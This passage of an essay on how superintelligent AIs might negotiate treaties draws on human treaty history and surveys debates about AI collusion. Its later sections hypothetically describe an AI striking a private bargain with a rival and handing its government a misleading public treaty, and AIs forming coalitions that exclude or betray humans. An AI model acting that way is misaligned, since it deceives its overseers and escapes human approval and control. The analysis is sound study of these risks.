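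Superintelligent AI systems might not find terms that they would all accept. The delegates who negotiated the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea never agreed on seabed mining, partly because the United States changed its position after Ronald Reagan became president. In April 1982, they gave up on consensus and adopted the convention by 130 votes to 4, with 17 abstentions. Industrialised states still objected to the mining rules, and governments negotiated changes to them from 1990 to 1994. Kikugawa (2009) puts the whole negotiation, including these changes, at 27 years.

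### What larger samples show

Moser and Rose, in *Why Do Trade Negotiations Take So Long?*, studied 88 regional trade agreements from 1988 to 2009 and found that talks lasted 28 months on average. In their model, doubling the number of parties lowers the chance of finishing at any given time by about 36 per cent, and including countries from different regions halves it. Agreements that covered services as well as goods did not take detectably longer to negotiate. This is weak evidence that the number of parties who must consent matters more than how much they have to discuss.

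Global trade talks show a similar pattern. The 1947 round had 23 participants and took six months, while the round that began in 1986 had 123 and took 91 months.

These figures include only talks that succeeded. Between 1980 and 2020, 42 per cent of the trade negotiations that the United States began with particular partners ended in failure, as did half of Canada's.

Negotiation often takes up less than half the time needed to negotiate and implement an agreement. A chart from the investment firm Apollo, *It takes on average 18 months to sign a trade deal* (2025), shows that American trade deals have taken 18 months on average to sign and 45 months to implement, both counted from the start of talks. If AIs had negotiated each deal instantly and nothing else had changed, the average deal would still have taken 27 months to implement.

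Domestic politics also affects how long negotiations take. The World Economic Forum (2016) reports estimates that American trade talks take about half as long when the other country has a monarch, and about 40 per cent less time when the deal is signed in a US presidential election year. Election years may work like the deadlines in bargaining experiments.

Haftel and Thompson's *Delayed Ratification* (2011) examined more than 2,500 investment treaties between pairs of countries. About half were in force within two years of signature, but a quarter were still not in force at the end of 2005. Greater legal hurdles slowed ratification.

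Some of the delay in human treaty-making has a purpose. Haftel and Thompson argue that ratification makes a promise more credible because it writes the promise into domestic law and strengthens the groups at home that support it. An AI that could show another AI exactly how it makes decisions might not need ratification.

### Comparing the steps

| Step | How governments do it | How superintelligent AIs might do it | What could still take time |
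|---|---|---|---|
| Learning about the other side | Intelligence, experts and inspectors | Reading code and sharing secrets in sealed computations | Looking for hidden weapons |
| Dividing the gains | Concessions, packages and holding out | Calculating every efficient deal | Agreeing which one to choose |
| Committing | Ratification, reputation and outside guarantors | Readable programs, a joint successor or sealed chips | Building hardware both sides trust |
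| Verifying | Satellites, instruments and site visits | Attestations and constant monitoring | Inspecting and dismantling physical equipment |
| Amending | New talks and new ratification | Replacing the agreed program | Getting consent from a side that would lose by the change |

A government cannot show another government its decision procedure, because nobody has a complete description of it. A government also cannot fix its future aims, since an election or a coup may change them. Governments rely instead on reputation, repeated dealings, inspection and sometimes a third party that promises to punish whoever breaks the agreement.

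The political scientist Barbara Walter argued in 1997 that such outside guarantors are especially important for ending civil wars. A peace settlement usually requires the two armies to disband or merge, and whichever side disarms first may be defenceless if the other cheats. She found that negotiations usually failed unless an outside power promised to protect both sides while they disarmed.

Two superintelligences would face the same danger, but there might be nobody strong enough to protect them. They could try to build a guarantor themselves, such as a joint successor. A third AI might also act as guarantor, even if it were no stronger than either of them, by credibly promising to join whichever side the other betrayed. It would need its own reason to keep that promise.

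### What slow negotiation makes possible

Delay gives people time to discover mistakes. In 1958, experts from eight countries agreed on a system of monitoring posts for detecting nuclear tests, and the United States and Britain were ready to negotiate a treaty based on it. Later American underground tests showed that the recommended methods were worse at distinguishing explosions from earthquakes than the experts had believed. A treaty signed that summer would have relied on a system that could miss violations.

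A superintelligence could reconsider a treaty thousands of times before signing it, so a fast agreement need not be careless. But new measurements of explosions revealed the experts' mistake, and thinking faster would not have made those explosions happen sooner.

Consultation can allow a third party to help resolve a dispute. In 1987, the Soviet Union wanted the INF Treaty to cover American warheads on 72 West German missiles, but the United States refused to include another country's weapons. The West German chancellor then announced that his country would dismantle the missiles if the two superpowers scrapped all of theirs. His promise, which the treaty did not mention, removed an obstacle that the two governments had not settled themselves. Two AIs that signed a treaty before anyone else knew about it could not receive such help.

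Negotiators can also leave a term vague when they cannot agree on its meaning, so that they can sign the rest of the treaty and return to the disagreement when they know more. Treves notes that the Law of the Sea Convention is extremely difficult to amend, but that later agreements add detail to some provisions, and courts and arbitrators interpret others. AIs could similarly leave unclear cases to a joint successor or another arbitrator, but they would have to trust its judgement for as long as the treaty lasted. Vague wording would be less useful in a contract that a simple program enforces, because the program needs a definite rule.

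Exit clauses protect parties from mistakes that nobody finds before signing. The test ban treaty lets a party withdraw on three months' notice if extraordinary events threaten its supreme interests. But an exit clause might make a treaty useless to an AI that would sign only if the other parties could never betray it.

Slow enforcement leaves time to investigate a false alarm. In 2014, the United States accused Russia of violating the INF Treaty. In December 2018, it gave Russia 60 days to return to compliance, and the following February it gave six months' notice of withdrawal. The delay gave both governments a chance to examine the evidence before either acted on it. But it did not save the treaty, and a country that was cheating could have used those years to build missiles.

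An automatic system could respond much faster, but it could also act on a mistake just as quickly. Suppose a monitor checks for violations once a second, and each check has a one-in-a-billion chance of a false alarm. The chance of at least one false alarm is about 3 per cent a year and about 61 per cent over 30 years. If the first alarm triggered the destruction of a side's chips, even a system this reliable would probably punish an innocent party eventually. AIs could require confirmation from independent instruments or wait a day before acting, as long as a cheater could not win the war in that time.

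Parties to an irrevocable agreement give up the right to leave, but an agreement made quickly can be revocable. Two AIs could sign a short truce within moments and spend longer on a permanent treaty. The 1958 moratorium on nuclear testing shows that this plan is weak when nothing enforces the truce. The plan could work better if both sides had already locked enough of their weapons to make a surprise attack pointless.

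### Whether AIs would wait for human approval

If AIs negotiated on behalf of governments, people might still have to approve the result. The negotiators in Moscow in 1963 could only initial the text. According to the joint announcement published by The American Presidency Project, the American and British negotiators then took it back to their governments. The ministers signed it 11 days later, the US Senate approved it on 24 September, and it came into force on 10 October, 77 days after the talks ended.

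An ordinary treaty can involve more steps. The New Zealand Ministry of Foreign Affairs and Trade's *International Treaty Making Guide 2026* (2026) lists cabinet approval and an analysis of the national interest before signature, then parliamentary scrutiny and changes to domestic law or practice before ratification. The guide also counts an amendment as a new treaty.

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) notes that developers can already make AI agents pause for human approval before they act. If governments kept this rule for treaties, the AIs would agree terms in seconds, but the terms would bind nobody until humans approved them weeks or years later. In an emergency, governments might instead approve a range of acceptable terms beforehand and let the AIs choose within it. Fear of a first strike would give them a strong reason to do so. Legislators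 would then be approving terms they had not seen, and a clever negotiator for the other side would look for the permitted treaty that was worst for their country.

An AI with its own goals might not wait for human approval. It could make a private bargain with its rival and present its government with a public treaty that served both AIs, as happens in the AI Futures Project's story. People would still take time to approve the treaty, but they would not know what they had agreed to.

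### Whether humans would be included

Yudkowsky argues that superintelligences able to verify each other would form a natural coalition that leaves humans out. Their goals could differ, as long as they all had something to gain from cooperating and each could make its cooperation depend on what the others would do. Humans could not join on these terms because they cannot predict a superintelligence well enough to know whether it will keep its word.

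In the prisoner's dilemma described earlier, suppose A is an AI and B is a human government that cannot tell whether A will cooperate. B's choice will then be the same whether or not A is honest, so A does better by defecting, even if B is trustworthy. Another AI that could read A's program would detect the betrayal beforehand and defect too.

A critic compared these AIs to lawyers. Prosecutors and defence lawyers share a technical language and deal with each other far more often than with any one client, yet the legal system mostly works for other people. Yudkowsky replied that all the lawyers together could not easily exterminate everyone else. This difference is important, but it means his argument requires an AI that can betray humans so completely that they cannot respond, like the victim of Fearon's gunslinger. If humans can still shut off an AI's electricity after a betrayal, they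 can give it a reason to cooperate without reading its code.

Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his work on nanotechnology, does not think collusion among many different AI systems can be taken for granted. He treats intelligence as an ability to perform tasks, not as proof that a system has a mind with lasting goals. A language model trained to predict text can imitate a power-seeking agent without wanting anything itself. A system that does not care what happens after it finishes its task would gain nothing by joining a coalition.

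Any member of a large conspiracy could also expose the others. If 20 AIs each had a 95 per cent chance of keeping the secret, and their choices were independent, the chance of all 20 keeping it would be about 36 per cent. But similar AIs may not choose independently. If all 20 reason in the same way, the chance could be close to 95 per cent.

Yudkowsky accepts that weaker systems might fail to cooperate, and that some possible group of superintelligences would also fail. But he thinks people would be unwise to count on this, because much more intelligent AIs could find a way to cooperate that nobody had anticipated. Drexler's argument is most convincing for systems that perform limited tasks. It is less reassuring about AIs that negotiate treaties for themselves, since an AI has to want something before it can bargain for it. The disagreement depends largely on which kind of system people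 will build, and whether the task-focused kind would remain common once the other existed.

Another objection is that AIs have no special loyalty to each other. An alliance between two AIs against humanity could end when one became strong enough to defeat the other, so an AI might do better to ally with humans against its rival. This could happen, especially while humans control resources that the AI needs. But if two AIs could make a binding agreement, each would have less reason to fear betrayal by the other than by a partner whose promises it could not enforce.

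Humans might not need their own place in the negotiations if one of the AIs cared about them. Suppose ten equally powerful AIs divide the universe equally, and only one values human life. Its tenth would be far more than people need to survive, so it could use that share to protect them. It could also trade part of its share for the others' promise to leave Earth alone. The other AIs would have to trust this AI to keep the deal, but they would not have to trust humans.

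Caring about humans could weaken an AI's bargaining position, however. In the earlier example, war was worth 0.5 to A and 0.3 to B, and both bargaining rules gave A 60 per cent of the prize. If war were worth only 0.2 to A because people would die in it, A's share would fall to 45 per cent. B might also threaten people because it knew that A would make concessions to protect them.

Yudkowsky's more basic objection is that nobody knows how to give an AI a goal as precise as placing some noticeable value on human happiness. He agrees that a superintelligence with that goal would need only a trivial share of its resources to keep humans alive. But an AI with a slightly different goal might bargain successfully for something few people would have asked for. It might, for example, copy people's minds into a small computer, kill their bodies, and let the copies live happily for what felt like a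 million years before turning them off.

People's strongest claim to a part in the negotiations might be that the AIs still needed them. The United States had to consult its European allies about the INF Treaty partly because its missiles stood on their land. Rival AIs on Earth would at first depend on data centres, power stations and chip factories that people owned and operated. A treaty that needed a year of new construction would give people many chances to demand terms or refuse to help, if they knew what the construction was for. If the AIs could bind themselves with equipment already running, people might learn of the treaty only after it was in force.
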